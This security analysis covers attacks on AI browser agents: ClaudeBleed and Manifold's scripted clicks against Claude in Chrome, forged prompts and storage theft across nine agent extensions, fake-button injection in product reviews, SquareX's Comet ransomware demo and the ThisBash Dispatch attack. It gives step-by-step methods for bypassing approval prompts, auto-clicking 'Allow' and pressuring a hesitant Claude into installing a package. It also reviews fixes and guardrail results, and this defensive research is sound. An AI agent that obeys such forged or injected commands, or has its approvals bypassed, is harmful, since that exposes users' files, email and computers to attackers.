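A rewritten label can undermine even an approval for a single action. If Claude had asked for permission to click a button labelled "Request feedback", the user could have agreed without knowing that the click would send the file to a stranger. The request would protect the user better if it said which file would be sent and to whom. But an agent that operates a website by looking at it learns what a click will do from the same page that the attacker may have changed.

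### What Anthropic fixed in May

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that an earlier report already covered the issue and that an upcoming release would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May, but LayerX found that the extension still received them. Anthropic had instead added an approval step for actions such as opening websites, clicking on pages and summarising their content.

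The new step was an improvement because Claude asked for approval in its side panel, where a script on claude.ai can't press a button. Sending messages of agreement was therefore no longer enough. LayerX concedes that its extension could not approve these requests directly.

LayerX still found two ways around the approval step. Claude's extension had an optional mode, "Act without asking", that skipped approvals. If the user had turned this mode on, the original attack worked as before. LayerX could detect when the mode was on.

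LayerX also found a way to open a separate Claude panel that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking". It published a video of its extension attacking version 1.0.70, in which Claude opened a Google Drive file named "Top Secret" and shared it with an outsider. CyberScoop reports, more carefully than LayerX's own summary, that LayerX's researcher, Gispan, found the flaw harder to exploit after the update but could still take over Claude in some scenarios.

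LayerX recommends that the extension and the website sign their messages to each other so that the extension can recognise genuine ones. This would not be enough on its own, because the attacker's script runs as the page's own code and could probably read a signing key stored in the page or get the page to sign a message. LayerX also suggests accepting messages from trusted extensions but not from websites. That would close the channel to the attacker's script, but Anthropic could no longer start tasks from claude.ai in the same way. LayerX's third suggestion is to tie each approval to a specific action and let it work only once, which would help even if an attacker could still send commands.

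### Did the attack really need "zero permissions"?

LayerX says that an extension with no permissions could take over Claude, which is true only in the narrow sense that the permissions entry in the extension's manifest can be empty. The manifest lists content scripts in a separate entry, along with the websites where each one runs. An extension with no listed permissions can therefore still have a script that reads and changes every page on claude.ai.

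For the user, that script amounts to site access, and Chrome shows its usual "Read and change your data" warning for claude.ai at installation. In a July article on the later Manifold findings, The Hacker News (2026) states the requirement more accurately than LayerX does, saying that a rogue extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai.

Access to claude.ai may also not have been enough for everything LayerX demonstrated. The script could send commands from claude.ai, but the renamed sharing button was in Google Drive, and a content script that runs only on claude.ai can't change a page in Google Drive. LayerX's written account doesn't explain how the button was renamed. Perhaps the extension had access to Google Drive too, in which case it could have pressed the sharing button itself. Or the researchers may have told Claude to change the label, since Koi notes that Claude's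 extension can run JavaScript in web pages.

LayerX is right that the attack needs little access and that a cautious user might still grant it, as with any tool for saving prompts. ClaudeBleed is better evidence than BragJack that an extension can use an agent to reach websites the user never gave the extension access to, because its extension was limited to claude.ai and the published accounts of BragJack include no such narrow test. The emails and the GitHub code are the strongest examples, since LayerX describes no changes to those sites' pages.

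Many extensions already have access to every website, and Chrome's warning for them does not specifically mention claude.ai. After an ordinary update, these extensions could start sending commands to Claude without needing new permissions.

Users also see a warning when they install Claude. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists 15 permissions that the extension requires and explains what each one is for. One lets the extension use Chrome's debugging tools, which is how Claude clicks, types and takes screenshots. Others let it manage tabs, download files and communicate with other Anthropic products on the computer. The list does not mention that the extension accepts messages from claude.ai, because that is not a permission.

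Chrome describes what each extension can do by itself, so a user can read two accurate descriptions without learning that one extension may be able to use the other's powers. The order of installation can make this even harder to notice. If someone installs a prompt manager for claude.ai and adds Claude's extension a year later, the prompt manager could then do far more than when the user approved it, even though its own permissions haven't changed.

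### Manifold: clicks that no person made

After ClaudeBleed, Anthropic also stopped claude.ai from sending arbitrary text to Claude. The site could request only nine tasks, whose prompts Anthropic had written and stored in the extension. LayerX could still send its own instructions to Claude in version 1.0.70, so Anthropic seems to have added this limit later. It was in place by version 1.0.72, which Manifold Security tested in May.

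Three of the nine tasks were practice exercises for new users. Three others used the delivery service DoorDash, the sales software Salesforce and the property site Zillow. In the remaining three, the agent read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar.

Manifold researcher Ax Sharma found that another extension could start any of these tasks by faking a click. Claude's extension runs a content script on claude.ai that waits for the user to click an onboarding button. The script reads which task the button stands for and tells the rest of the extension to open the side panel with the matching prompt. Because content scripts from different extensions share the page's DOM, another extension can add such a button to the page and click it with a script.

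Browsers mark each click as coming from either the user or a script in the page. Claude's content script did not check this mark. The researchers proposed a one-line fix that would reject scripted clicks.

That fix would have blocked the route Manifold found, but it would not have proved that the user wanted the task. An extension that can change a page can also place a real button underneath something the user is about to click. The browser would then record a genuine click, even though the user did not know it would start a task.

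Manifold demonstrated the flaw by pasting six lines of code into the browser's developer console on claude.ai, then saw in the browser's log that Claude's extension had accepted a scripted click. In the default mode, "Ask before acting", the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, Claude started the task without the user's approval.

#### How serious was the scripted click?

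Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. These scores look high, because an attacker could choose among nine prompts but not write a new one, and the results appeared in a side panel that the attacker's script could not read. The Hacker News does not describe any step where the attacker obtains what Claude has read. The BragJack flaw in Edge, which gave an attacker control of the agent, scored only 4.2.

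The attack could still do harm without giving the attacker any information. TechRadar reports that the nine tasks include changing sales leads in Salesforce. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warns that an attacker could also have Claude send emails or alter documents. That warning fits ClaudeBleed better than it fits an attack limited to nine fixed prompts, unless one of those prompts includes such an action.

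A thief would have a better chance by combining the fake click with prompt injection. The thief could email hidden instructions to the victim, then start the Gmail task so that Claude would read them. This is speculation, and the instructions would have to get past Anthropic's defences against prompt injection. But a fixed list of prompts doesn't fully determine what an agent will do, because the agent also reads new material during the task.

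Manifold classifies the scripted click as indirect prompt injection, which is confusing because the attacker doesn't place any instructions in the content that Claude reads. "Confused deputy" is a better description because Claude's content script has permission to start tasks, and another extension gets it to use that permission.

#### A panel that could start without approvals

Manifold also found that if the side panel's web address contained a particular setting, the panel opened in "Act without asking" mode without requesting the user's consent. A red banner warned that Claude could now take most actions online, but it appeared only after the session had started.

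An attacker could not use this setting directly, because only Claude's extension could create the panel's address. Manifold worried that a future bug might let an attacker create the address too. The attacker could then use a fake click to start one of the nine tasks without any approval.

This resembles LayerX's finding from early May, when its extension opened a panel that skipped approvals in version 1.0.70. Manifold found no way to do this from another extension in version 1.0.72. Anthropic may have closed the route between the two versions but left the setting in place, although neither firm confirms this. If so, Manifold's worry was reasonable, since an attacker had recently been able to do something very similar.

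#### Anthropic's response

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said the report on ClaudeBleed already covered the scripted click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated the finding about the panel's address as informational, not as a flaw, because only the extension used the setting, and only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

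Malwarebytes says instead that Anthropic closed both reports as resolved. The Hacker News's version is probably more accurate because it gives separate reasons for each report. It also says that Anthropic marked its internal report on ClaudeBleed as resolved before 9 June, which may explain the confusion.

On 7 July, Manifold examined version 1.0.80 and found that the relevant code had not changed since May. The Hacker News independently downloaded the same version from the Chrome Web Store, went through all 90 of its JavaScript files and found both weaknesses. This is stronger evidence than usual for a security company's finding, though it confirms only that the weaknesses are in the code, not everything an attacker might achieve with them. The Hacker News found no patch, CVE or public response from Anthropic as of 14 July.

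Anthropic's decision about the panel's address is easier to defend than its handling of the scripted click. Scheduled tasks need a way to run while the user is away, and nobody had shown that an outsider could change the setting. Anthropic had accepted that the problem underlying the scripted click needed a complete fix, and a partial fix would have taken one line of code. Malwarebytes summarises the researchers' objection as being that the list of nine tasks changed what someone could ask without restricting who could ask it.

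### Patch status in December 2026

Anthropic has fixed ShadowPrompt and blocked the part of ClaudeBleed that let a script on claude.ai send any prompt to the extension. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the scripted click.

The last version that outsiders are known to have checked for the fix is 1.0.80. Anthropic's *Claude*, the extension's page in the Chrome Web Store, lists 12 million users and a newer version, 1.0.84, dated 28 July, but the version number doesn't show whether the fix is included. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* described new features in December 2025, but by July 2026 the company's help collection for the extension, *Claude in Chrome*, contained five articles and no release notes. Without release notes or a CVE, users have to rely on someone examining the extension's code to learn whether it includes the fix.

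Anthropic made the extension generally available in August. Its announcement discusses malicious instructions in websites, emails and documents at length but doesn't mention commands from other extensions.

Anthropic has also changed the approval modes that the July assessment depended on. "Ask before acting" is now called "Manually approve", and "Act without asking" is now "Skip all approvals". A new mode between them, "Automatically approve", relies on Anthropic's automated safety check. For most subscribers, the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and starts in this new mode.

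This change could make the scripted click more dangerous if it can still start a task in the new panel, which no published test has shown. In July, a user with the default settings had to approve the forged task. Now Claude may read the user's email without asking, because the prompt requests it and the action doesn't look unsafe. The automatic check might still stop Claude from sending the contents to a stranger.

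Users can choose "Manually approve" to restore the approval step, and the panel remembers their choice. They can also return to the classic panel. With either setting, another extension can still make requests, but the user gets a chance to refuse them.

The new panel may also give attackers another way to send commands. Anthropic says users can start a session in the side panel and continue it on the web. An extension with access to claude.ai might therefore be able to type into the session's chat box, much as LayerX typed into ChatGPT in 2025, without sending a message to Claude's extension. In November 2026, after showing that an extension could command the user's computer through a feature called Claude Dispatch, Weizman wrote that Cowork sessions allow "the very same attack". Weizman gave no separate demonstration for Cowork but promised to publish more later. If the claim is correct,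 checking clicks and restricting messages to the extension will not be enough, because the attacker can use the same text box as the user.

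## Forged messages between the parts of an agent

Claude's extension at least checked which website a command came from. Lee and colleagues studied nine other products and found that the component that carries out the user's requests usually accepted commands without checking who had sent them. An ordinary web page can't exploit this because browsers hide extensions' messaging functions from a page's scripts, but a page that has taken over its own renderer process can send messages anyway. Such a page could give the agent instructions in eight of the nine products and read private data the agent had stored in all nine.

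### Which products the researchers tested

In October 2025, the researchers searched the Chrome Web Store for "AI agent" and, from the first 40 results, kept the extensions that take instructions from a user and use a language model to answer questions or act on web pages. They also included extensions with more than 4,000 stars on GitHub. This gave them seven agent extensions. The two browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, were the only open-source ones that the researchers knew of that were still in active development. The sample leaves out Comet because closed-source browsers are much harder to analyse. Claude in Chrome is not in the sample either.

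Sider, which summarises tabs, had 6 million users, while the other five extensions in the sample with a published user count had about 990,000 in total.

All nine products keep the agent's main components out of the processes that render web pages. In the extensions and BrowserOS, only the content scripts run there. Vibe runs its task panel in a separate renderer process and handles the work with the language model in the browser process and a helper process. Both designs are meant to stop a malicious page that takes over its renderer from taking over the agent too. But the agent has to read pages, so its main components must exchange messages with the processes that render them, and the attacks use those messages.

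### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a web page that exploits a memory corruption bug, which is a mistake in how the browser handles memory that can let a page run the attacker's machine code. Either the victim must open the page in a browser where the agent is active, or the agent must open it while working on a task.

A malicious page can attack without being installed or granted permissions, but it needs a working exploit for the victim's version of the browser. A malicious extension doesn't need a browser bug once someone has installed it.

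Lee and colleagues argue that suitable bugs are common. They count 295 Chrome vulnerabilities published between January 2023 and December 2025, including about six memory corruption bugs a month. On average, at least one bug every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer process. These figures show that such bugs keep appearing, but not that an ordinary criminal can get one before Google fixes it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but listed the "strong requirements of the threat model" as a concern, since the attacker must find an unknown bug or obtain one from someone else.

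An attacker could also use a known bug against people whose browsers are out of date. The risk may be greater for small AI browsers than for Chrome, because their users have to wait for the developer to adopt Chromium's latest fixes. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) notes that teams without browser expertise often build these products, and that small decisions, such as which browser version to use, can have enormous unintended effects on privacy.

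The attack is still easier than the usual way of getting from one website to another. In a browser without an agent, site isolation largely confines a hijacked renderer to the site it was already displaying. Pages from the same site can share a process, and *State of Browser Process-Isolation* (Kilger, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6% of the popular domains it examined turned on any protection against this. But to get from a malicious page to the victim's Gmail, the attacker would normally need a second bug to escape the sandbox, and such bugs are hard to find and exploit. An agent removes the need for the second bug because it already has access to Gmail.

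### Forged prompts

The researchers' first attack makes the agent carry out a task that the user never requested. It works like this:

1. The victim's browser opens the attacker's page, and the page takes over the renderer process that is drawing it.
2. The agent's content script is running in the same process, so the attacker's code can send messages as if it were that script.
3. The attacker's code sends the kind of message that the task panel sends when the user types a new request.
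4. The browser process delivers the message to the background script, together with the true address of the page it came from.
5. The background script ignores the address, takes the text for a request from the user and sends it to the language model.

The browser correctly attaches the sender's address to the request, so a background script that checked the address could detect that the request came from a web page and not from the task panel. This check did not help against ClaudeBleed, because the forged messages came from a website that Claude's extension was supposed to trust.

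The researchers demonstrated the attack on BrowserOS with a test copy of HotCRP, a system for submitting papers to academic conferences. The victim, who was signed in to HotCRP, opened the attacker's page. On the attacker's instructions, BrowserOS went to HotCRP, downloaded the victim's unpublished paper, read it and summarised the abstract. It then opened a web address on the attacker's site that contained the summary, so the attacker's server received the text in an ordinary page request.

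That is five actions in a row, whereas the researchers' prompt injections failed whenever a task needed several. They conclude that forged prompts are more dependable, which is plausible, but they give a success rate only for prompt injection. They report that every result they list worked, but not how many attempts each took or whether a model ever refused.

### Requests for stored data

The second attack doesn't involve the language model. Agents store information on the user's computer, such as past conversations and the user's name or email address. Many also store an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer to a model provider. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

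Content scripts can access Chrome's usual storage area for extensions by default. The attacker's code therefore poses as the agent's content script again and requests a stored item from the browser process. The browser process checks whether the renderer process that sent the request has loaded the agent's content script. The check passes because the agent is active on the attacker's page, so the browser process returns the data.

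HARPA AI kept its data in a different kind of storage. Content scripts can't open this storage directly, because it belongs to the extension's own origin. But HARPA AI also let content scripts request the same data through a message channel, which the attacker could use instead.

The table combines the results of both attacks. "Full control" means the attacker could make the agent read pages, click buttons, type text and open web addresses.

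| Product | Main purpose | Users or GitHub stars | What forged prompts could do | What the attacker could read from storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | Summarising tabs | 6 million users | Read pages | API key, email address, conversations |
| HARPA AI | Summarising tabs | 400,000 users | Read pages, use past conversations | API key, conversations |
| Magical | Filling in text | 300,000 users | Read pages, open web addresses | Name, email address |
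| Bardeen | Automating tasks | 200,000 users | Read pages, open web addresses | Name, email address |
| Nanobrowser | Automating tasks | 50,000 users | Full control, use past conversations | API key, conversations |
| WebPilot | Summarising tabs | 40,000 users | Nothing | API key, conversations |
| Eko | Automating tasks | 4,700 stars | Full control | API key, conversations |
| BrowserOS | Automating tasks | 7,400 stars | Full control, use past conversations | API key |
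| Vibe | Summarising tabs | 82 stars | Read pages, use past conversations | API key |

WebPilot resisted forged prompts only because its abilities are so limited. It reads and summarises certain pages but can't operate a website, so an attacker who commands it gains little.

The worst results come from products that few people use. Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS gave the attacker full control. Of these, only Nanobrowser has a published user count, which is less than 1% of Sider's 6 million. For Sider's users, the theft of stored data looks like the bigger danger. A forged prompt could make Sider read a page on another website, but Sider can't open a web address or type, so the attacker couldn't have used it to send the text out, as happened with BrowserOS. The text may have come back in the reply to the forged message, but this isn't explicit in the paper.

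A second demonstration, against Nanobrowser, used both attacks. The victim had earlier opened a job posting and asked Nanobrowser to find suitable candidates. The attacker's page took that conversation from storage, then sent Nanobrowser a forged prompt to email a person of the attacker's choice about the job. Nanobrowser wrote the email, which contained a malicious link, and sent it from the victim's Gmail account. The recipient would have had little reason to suspect the message, because it came from the real address of an acquaintance or recruiter and matched the sender's current work.

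Lee and colleagues ran all of these tests on an older version of Chromium, 130.0.6723.160, using two bugs that were already public. They installed the extensions on that version and rebuilt the two browsers on top of it. This is a fair way to test what happens after a page has taken over its renderer, without needing a secret bug. It does not show that anyone could have attacked users of an up-to-date browser at the time, and the paper reports no attacks on real victims.

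The reviewers also questioned how new the attacks were. Kim and Lee had shown in 2023 that a hijacked renderer could forge messages from an extension's content script and access the extension's storage. Lee and colleagues answer that their messages imitate the task panel, which developers treat as a trusted part of the agent. The technique seems much the same, but the consequences are worse because an agent accepts open-ended commands.

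### Two missing checks and how to add them

The researchers trace the attacks to two mistakes. The background script did not verify that a prompt came from the user, and renderer processes had unrestricted access to stored data. Both mistakes rest on the assumption that messages between an agent's own parts must be genuine. Chrome's documentation warns developers not to make this assumption about messages from content scripts.

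They propose four guidelines:

- **Check where each prompt comes from.** The background script should accept a prompt only if the address attached by the browser process is that of the extension's own task panel. A hijacked web page would fail this check.
- **Restrict access to storage.** Chrome has a setting that closes an extension's storage to content scripts. When a content script needs something, it should ask the background script, which should hand over only items on a short list of harmless ones, such as the user's choice of colour theme.
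- **Share as little as possible with renderer processes.** Sider let its content scripts read the user's API key so that they could test whether a model was available. The background script could have run that test without showing them the key.
- **Preserve the integrity of the prompt.** Prompt injection can override even a genuine request, so the researchers propose a guardrail that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for.

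The first guideline is the most valuable, and it takes almost no work to follow. The researchers' example adds a single condition to the code that receives prompts. But the guideline suits only agents that take all their prompts from the panel. Claude's extension was also meant to start tasks from claude.ai, so it could not have used such a simple rule.

The researchers reported their findings to all nine developers. When they wrote the paper, BrowserOS had fixed the reported problems and the other eight had not responded.

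BrowserOS then changed its design, which made a similar attack easier. Its task panel now sends the user's prompts to a small MCP server on the user's computer instead of a background script. Lee and colleagues confirmed that a malicious web page could send forged prompts to this server too, without a memory corruption bug. The same-origin policy offers limited protection, since a forged prompt can do damage even if the page can't read the server's response. The reviewers' main objection therefore doesn't apply to the new design, because the attacker needs only an ordinary web page. Lee and colleagues don't say whether BrowserOS has since fixed this.

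### How well the guardrail worked

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of only one of their proposals, the guardrail against prompt injection. They added it to BrowserOS and Nanobrowser, which both split work between a planner that decides the next step and a navigator that chooses the individual clicks.

The guardrail hides the content of web pages from the planner, so text on a page can't add instructions to the plan. The navigator still has to see the page, so the guardrail uses a second language model to check each action the navigator proposes against the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions. In one test, the user had asked the agent to add a line to a post about a Star Trek series. Injected text led the navigator to propose visiting an unrelated login page, and the second model blocked the action.

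The test used 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of practice websites and tasks for web agents. The researchers tried to make the agent visit a web address, and they adapted some of their attacks to get past BrowserOS's existing defences.

| | BrowserOS, original | BrowserOS, with guardrail | Nanobrowser, original | Nanobrowser, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 89% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
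| Ordinary tasks completed | 20% | 14% | 27% | 29% |

In BrowserOS, hiding web pages from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attacks, and the second model stopped the other 15. Nanobrowser's planner already worked without the page's content, so all the protection there came from the second model.

BrowserOS went from 20 completed tasks to 14, a loss of almost a third, though the researchers call it modest. With only 100 tasks, some of that loss could be chance, as Nanobrowser's small gain presumably is. But some loss is to be expected from a planner that can't see the page. When a user asked for a trending post on a Pittsburgh forum, the original planner could see which posts the site listed as "hot", while the planner that couldn't see the page picked the first post.

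The 100% block rate is also limited evidence that the guardrail works, because it covers only one kind of attack. Every attack asked for a visit to an irrelevant address, which is easy to recognise as unrelated to the task, and the paper describes no attacks designed to fool the second model. The guardrail would not stop a forged prompt either, because, like Anthropic's action classifier, it would be checking actions against a request that the attacker had written.

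Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, provide some independent support for the approach. They tested six configurations of open-source web agents with seven language models, though none as a browser extension. Attacks succeeded in 32.55% of the cases where the agent was capable of the action. In controlled comparisons, agents were safer when they filtered what they took from a page and tied their plans to the user's goal. The software around the model made a large difference. With GPT-4o, one agent resisted 84% of attacks and another resisted 43%.

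Wu and colleagues also address a problem with Lee and colleagues' figures, which don't distinguish agents that resist an attacker's instructions from agents that aren't good enough at using websites to carry them out. Wu and colleagues gave each agent a harmless version of every attack task and excluded the cases where it failed both versions. Lee and colleagues made no such correction, and their agents completed fewer than a third of ordinary tasks. Their longer prompt injections may therefore have failed partly because the agents weren't skilled enough to follow them, in which case those attacks could start to work as agents improve.

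### A fake button in a product review

An agent can also do something harmful while it faithfully follows the user's request. Choi, Kim and colleagues showed this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) with Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser and Antigravity, a Google coding agent that can also browse the web. The attacker only needs to post a comment or review on a website that the victim's agent will read, without using a malicious extension or a browser bug.

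These agents turn a web page into a simplified, numbered list of items for the language model. To press a button, the model replies with the button's number, and the agent looks up the matching button. All three agents numbered the items in order, so an attacker could predict the number of the "Buy Now" button on a shopping page.

The attacker writes a review that includes text resembling an entry in the agent's list. The fake entry describes a button for reading more of the review but has the number of the "Buy Now" button. When a user asks the agent to summarise the reviews, the model processes the fake entry as if it were real and outputs a command to click that button to show more text. The agent clicks "Buy Now" instead and buys the product.

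LayerX fooled Claude in a similar way by renaming the sharing button in Google Drive, but that attack required changing the page in the victim's browser. Here the attacker only writes a review, and the page and its buttons stay unchanged.

Claude in Chrome asked the user for approval before it clicked. The request showed that Claude wanted to click something on the page, but it didn't include what or why, so the user could not tell this click from a legitimate one. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it gave items random identifiers that an attacker could not predict.

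This attack is hard for guardrails like Lee and colleagues' to stop. Opening the rest of a review fits a request to summarise reviews, so a checker given only the proposed click and the model's explanation would probably allow it. Choi and colleagues did not test that guardrail, but they judged that neither checking whether actions match the user's request nor fixing a plan in advance would prevent their attack. In their tests of the strongest published defences, ordinary prompt injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while their method succeeded in up to 50%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

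Two other studies examined how agents carry data between websites. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven products and found that they differed widely in what they let an agent read. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that succeeded with a prompt injection could use the agent to steal content from other sites or act on them as the user. They carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found that several of the other products met the conditions for it. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents often moved data between origins in ways the policy is meant to prevent, even without an attack. They also built a defence called SOPGuard into BrowserOS.

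## From the browser to commands on the computer

Most of the attacks so far could not start a program on the victim's computer, but two demonstrations did. In November 2025, SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* demonstrated running ransomware through Comet. A year later, Weizman published ThisBash, in which an extension on claude.ai got Claude's desktop application to install software.

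Running commands gives an attacker much more power than reading files. A command normally has the permissions of the user's account, so it can read, change or delete almost anything the user can. It can also install a program that keeps running after the user closes the browser and removes the malicious extension.

### Native messaging, the usual exception

A browser runs a page's code as soon as someone opens a link. If that code could start programs, any website could install software on its visitors' computers, so browsers confine pages to a sandbox. Extensions can do far more than pages, but they can't start arbitrary programs either.

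Some extensions still need help from a program on the computer. A password manager, for example, may keep its passwords in a desktop application and use a small extension to fill them in. Chrome extensions used to reach such applications through plug-ins that used an old interface called NPAPI. When Google decided to drop those plug-ins, it added native messaging to replace them for this purpose (Ulanov, 2013, *Connecting Chrome apps and extensions with native applications*).

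Google's *Native messaging* describes the procedure:

1. The application saves a file on the computer that gives the program's name and location and lists the IDs of the extensions that may contact it. The list can't contain wildcards, so a developer can't admit every extension at once.
2. The extension declares the native messaging permission in its manifest.
3. The extension's background script names the program it wants to contact. A content script can't do this itself and has to send its message through the background script.
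4. Chrome checks the list, starts the program as a separate process and tells it which extension is calling.
5. The extension and the program exchange messages.

Mozilla's *WebExtensions/Native Messaging* points out that the browser does not install or manage the program. A malicious extension therefore can't bring its own program. It needs one that is already on the computer and lists the extension's ID. Even then, the extension can only send messages, and the program's developer decides what those messages can do. For example, a password manager can return a password for one website and ignore everything else.

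Even with this protection, an extension allowed to send messages to a program can control the computer if the program runs any command it receives. The protection also relies on nobody else being able to use an approved extension's ID, but in Comet others could.

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, also registers a native messaging program. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* reports that it did so for seven browsers on one Mac without asking, although only two of them were installed. The registration approved three extension IDs, but the blogger had never installed a Claude browser extension.

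"Spyware" is too strong a word, because the program does nothing until an approved extension calls it, and the blogger reports no misuse. The post also assumes that anyone who compromised one of the three extensions could immediately run code outside the browser's sandbox. According to its description, the program lets Claude control the browser rather than the reverse, so an attacker might also need to exploit a flaw in the program. The complaint about consent is fair, though, because the blogger found the registration only by searching the disk.

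### How agents open other routes

People want agents to edit spreadsheets, organise folders and test software, so an agent's connection to the computer has to allow much more than a password manager's does. MCP is one common way to provide this connection. Some MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools or data, run on the user's computer, and the AI application starts them by running a command. A function that adds a local MCP server can therefore start any program unless the developer limits which commands it accepts.

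Mistakes in these connections can expose a computer even without a malicious browser extension. Koi's *PromptJacking* describes flaws in Anthropic's Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes connectors for Claude Desktop. The connectors put text into commands without first making it safe, so a malicious website could run commands on the user's computer when the user asked Claude an ordinary question. Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 0.1.9, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling remote code execution*.

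Those connectors were never meant to run a website's commands, but Comet and Claude Desktop were designed to run commands, and the question there was who could use that feature.

### Comet's hidden extensions

Comet has two built-in extensions. The Agentic extension carries out the agent's actions, and the Analytics extension processes browser data and monitors the Agentic extension. Neither appears in Comet's list of extensions, and users can't turn them off.

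SquareX, which sells browser security software, found that the Agentic extension could use an MCP interface to run any command on the computer. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, both extensions communicated only with perplexity.ai subdomains. An attacker's script that ran on a trusted page could use the access intended for Perplexity's own code. The weakness is similar to that of Claude's extension, which trusted claude.ai's subdomains before ShadowPrompt.

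SquareX's demonstration went like this:

1. The researchers turned on developer mode, a setting that lets people load extensions from the disk instead of a store.
2. They loaded a malicious extension that had the Analytics extension's ID, and it took the original's place.
3. The malicious extension put a script into a perplexity.ai page.
4. The script passed a command to the Agentic extension.
5. The Agentic extension used the MCP interface to run WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware.

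SquareX calls the impersonation in the second step "extension stomping". It works because Chromium calculates an extension's ID from a public key, which anyone can copy from one extension's manifest into another's. An extension store would not publish the impostor under the original's ID, but a browser in developer mode may load it from a folder. Copying the key could presumably also get a malicious extension past native messaging's list of approved IDs.

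Lionel Litty, chief security architect at Menlo Security, told Security Buzz in *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that nobody should be able to replace a core part of Comet from its extensions page, even in developer mode. Litty did not object to built-in extensions themselves, which are common in Chromium-based browsers.

### Perplexity's denial

Perplexity called the work "fake security research" in a statement to SecurityWeek (*SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*). Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer argued mainly that a person, not Comet's assistant, had to turn on developer mode and load the malware by hand, according to TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*).

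SquareX agrees that its researchers did both. Nishant Sharma, its head of security research, told Help Net Security that they chose this method because it let them show what the interface could do without breaking into Perplexity. He expected a real attacker to use a cross-site scripting flaw on perplexity.ai or to tamper with the victim's network traffic. SquareX demonstrated neither attack, and tampering with the traffic would normally require getting past the site's encryption.

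Perplexity's objection is reasonable for the attack SquareX filmed, because someone who can be persuaded to turn on developer mode and load an unfamiliar extension can probably be persuaded to run ransomware directly. Litty likewise told Security Buzz that the attack had to clear "a significant bar" and was no cause for panic.

The objection is a weaker defence of the interface itself, because a single flaw in a trusted page could have allowed a website to run commands on its visitors' computers. Yomtov reported a flaw of this kind on a claude.ai subdomain five weeks after SquareX's publication. BragJack later showed that an ordinary extension could put code into Comet's trusted page and read local files without developer mode. Perplexity had disabled the MCP interface long before then, and the published BragJack results for Comet don't include running commands.

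#### Did users agree to this?

Perplexity also rejected SquareX's claim that Comet could run local commands without the user's consent. Dwyer said that users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the command to run and must confirm any further command. Nishant Sharma replied that the researchers had not installed an MCP server, specified an MCP command or given any extra consent. SquareX told SecurityWeek that the ransomware ran immediately when its researchers reopened Comet.

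Both descriptions could be accurate. Perplexity may be describing what happens when a user adds an MCP server through Comet's settings, while SquareX's script used the interface underneath those settings. If Comet asked for consent only in the settings, a script that bypassed them would not trigger the request. Neither company has published enough to confirm this.

#### The report, the update and the replications

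The companies also disagree about whether SquareX properly reported the problem. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November 2025 and had received no response when it published on 19 November. Perplexity says it received a link to a Google document that it couldn't open, asked for access and heard nothing more.

After the publication, Perplexity updated Comet without announcing it, and SquareX's attack began to return the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity confirmed the change to Help Net Security and described it as a precaution in case the publicity led other people to try their own attacks. The update does not prove that the original attack was realistic. But Perplexity went too far when it told TechRadar that the report was "entirely false", because it has acknowledged that the interface existed and that Comet used it to run local MCP servers.

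SquareX says that three outside researchers repeated the attack, but neither TechRadar nor Help Net Security names them or describes their tests. If they repeated the published demonstration, they confirmed that the interface ran commands without asking the user for consent, as SquareX claims. That test would not show that an attacker could reach the interface without the user's help.

Nishant Sharma did not know whether Perplexity would turn the interface back on, but hoped it would tell users first. SquareX had also asked Perplexity to let users opt out.

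### ThisBash: from claude.ai to Claude Desktop

Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop. Anthropic launched it on 17 March 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026). A user on a train might ask Claude to find a spreadsheet on their home computer and write a summary of it. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that these instructions can lead Claude to read, move or delete files, control the browser and use other applications.

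The help page describes Dispatch as a connection between the phone and the desktop. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The website had no link to Dispatch. The Russian news site SecurityLab points out that this hid the feature but did not restrict access to it.

The attack needed an extension that could run scripts on claude.ai, and a user who was signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop with Dispatch turned on. The computer had to be awake and the desktop application open. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) and SecurityLab describe the steps:

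1. The extension's script opened Dispatch in a small, inactive window and found the user's Claude Desktop session.
2. Posing as the user, the script asked Claude to install a package from npm, a collection of software for JavaScript programmers.
3. Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package, and the script used prompt forcing to reassure it.
4. Claude's requests for approval appeared in the window, where the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second.
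5. Claude installed the package, which included a script that ran during installation and opened the computer's Calculator.

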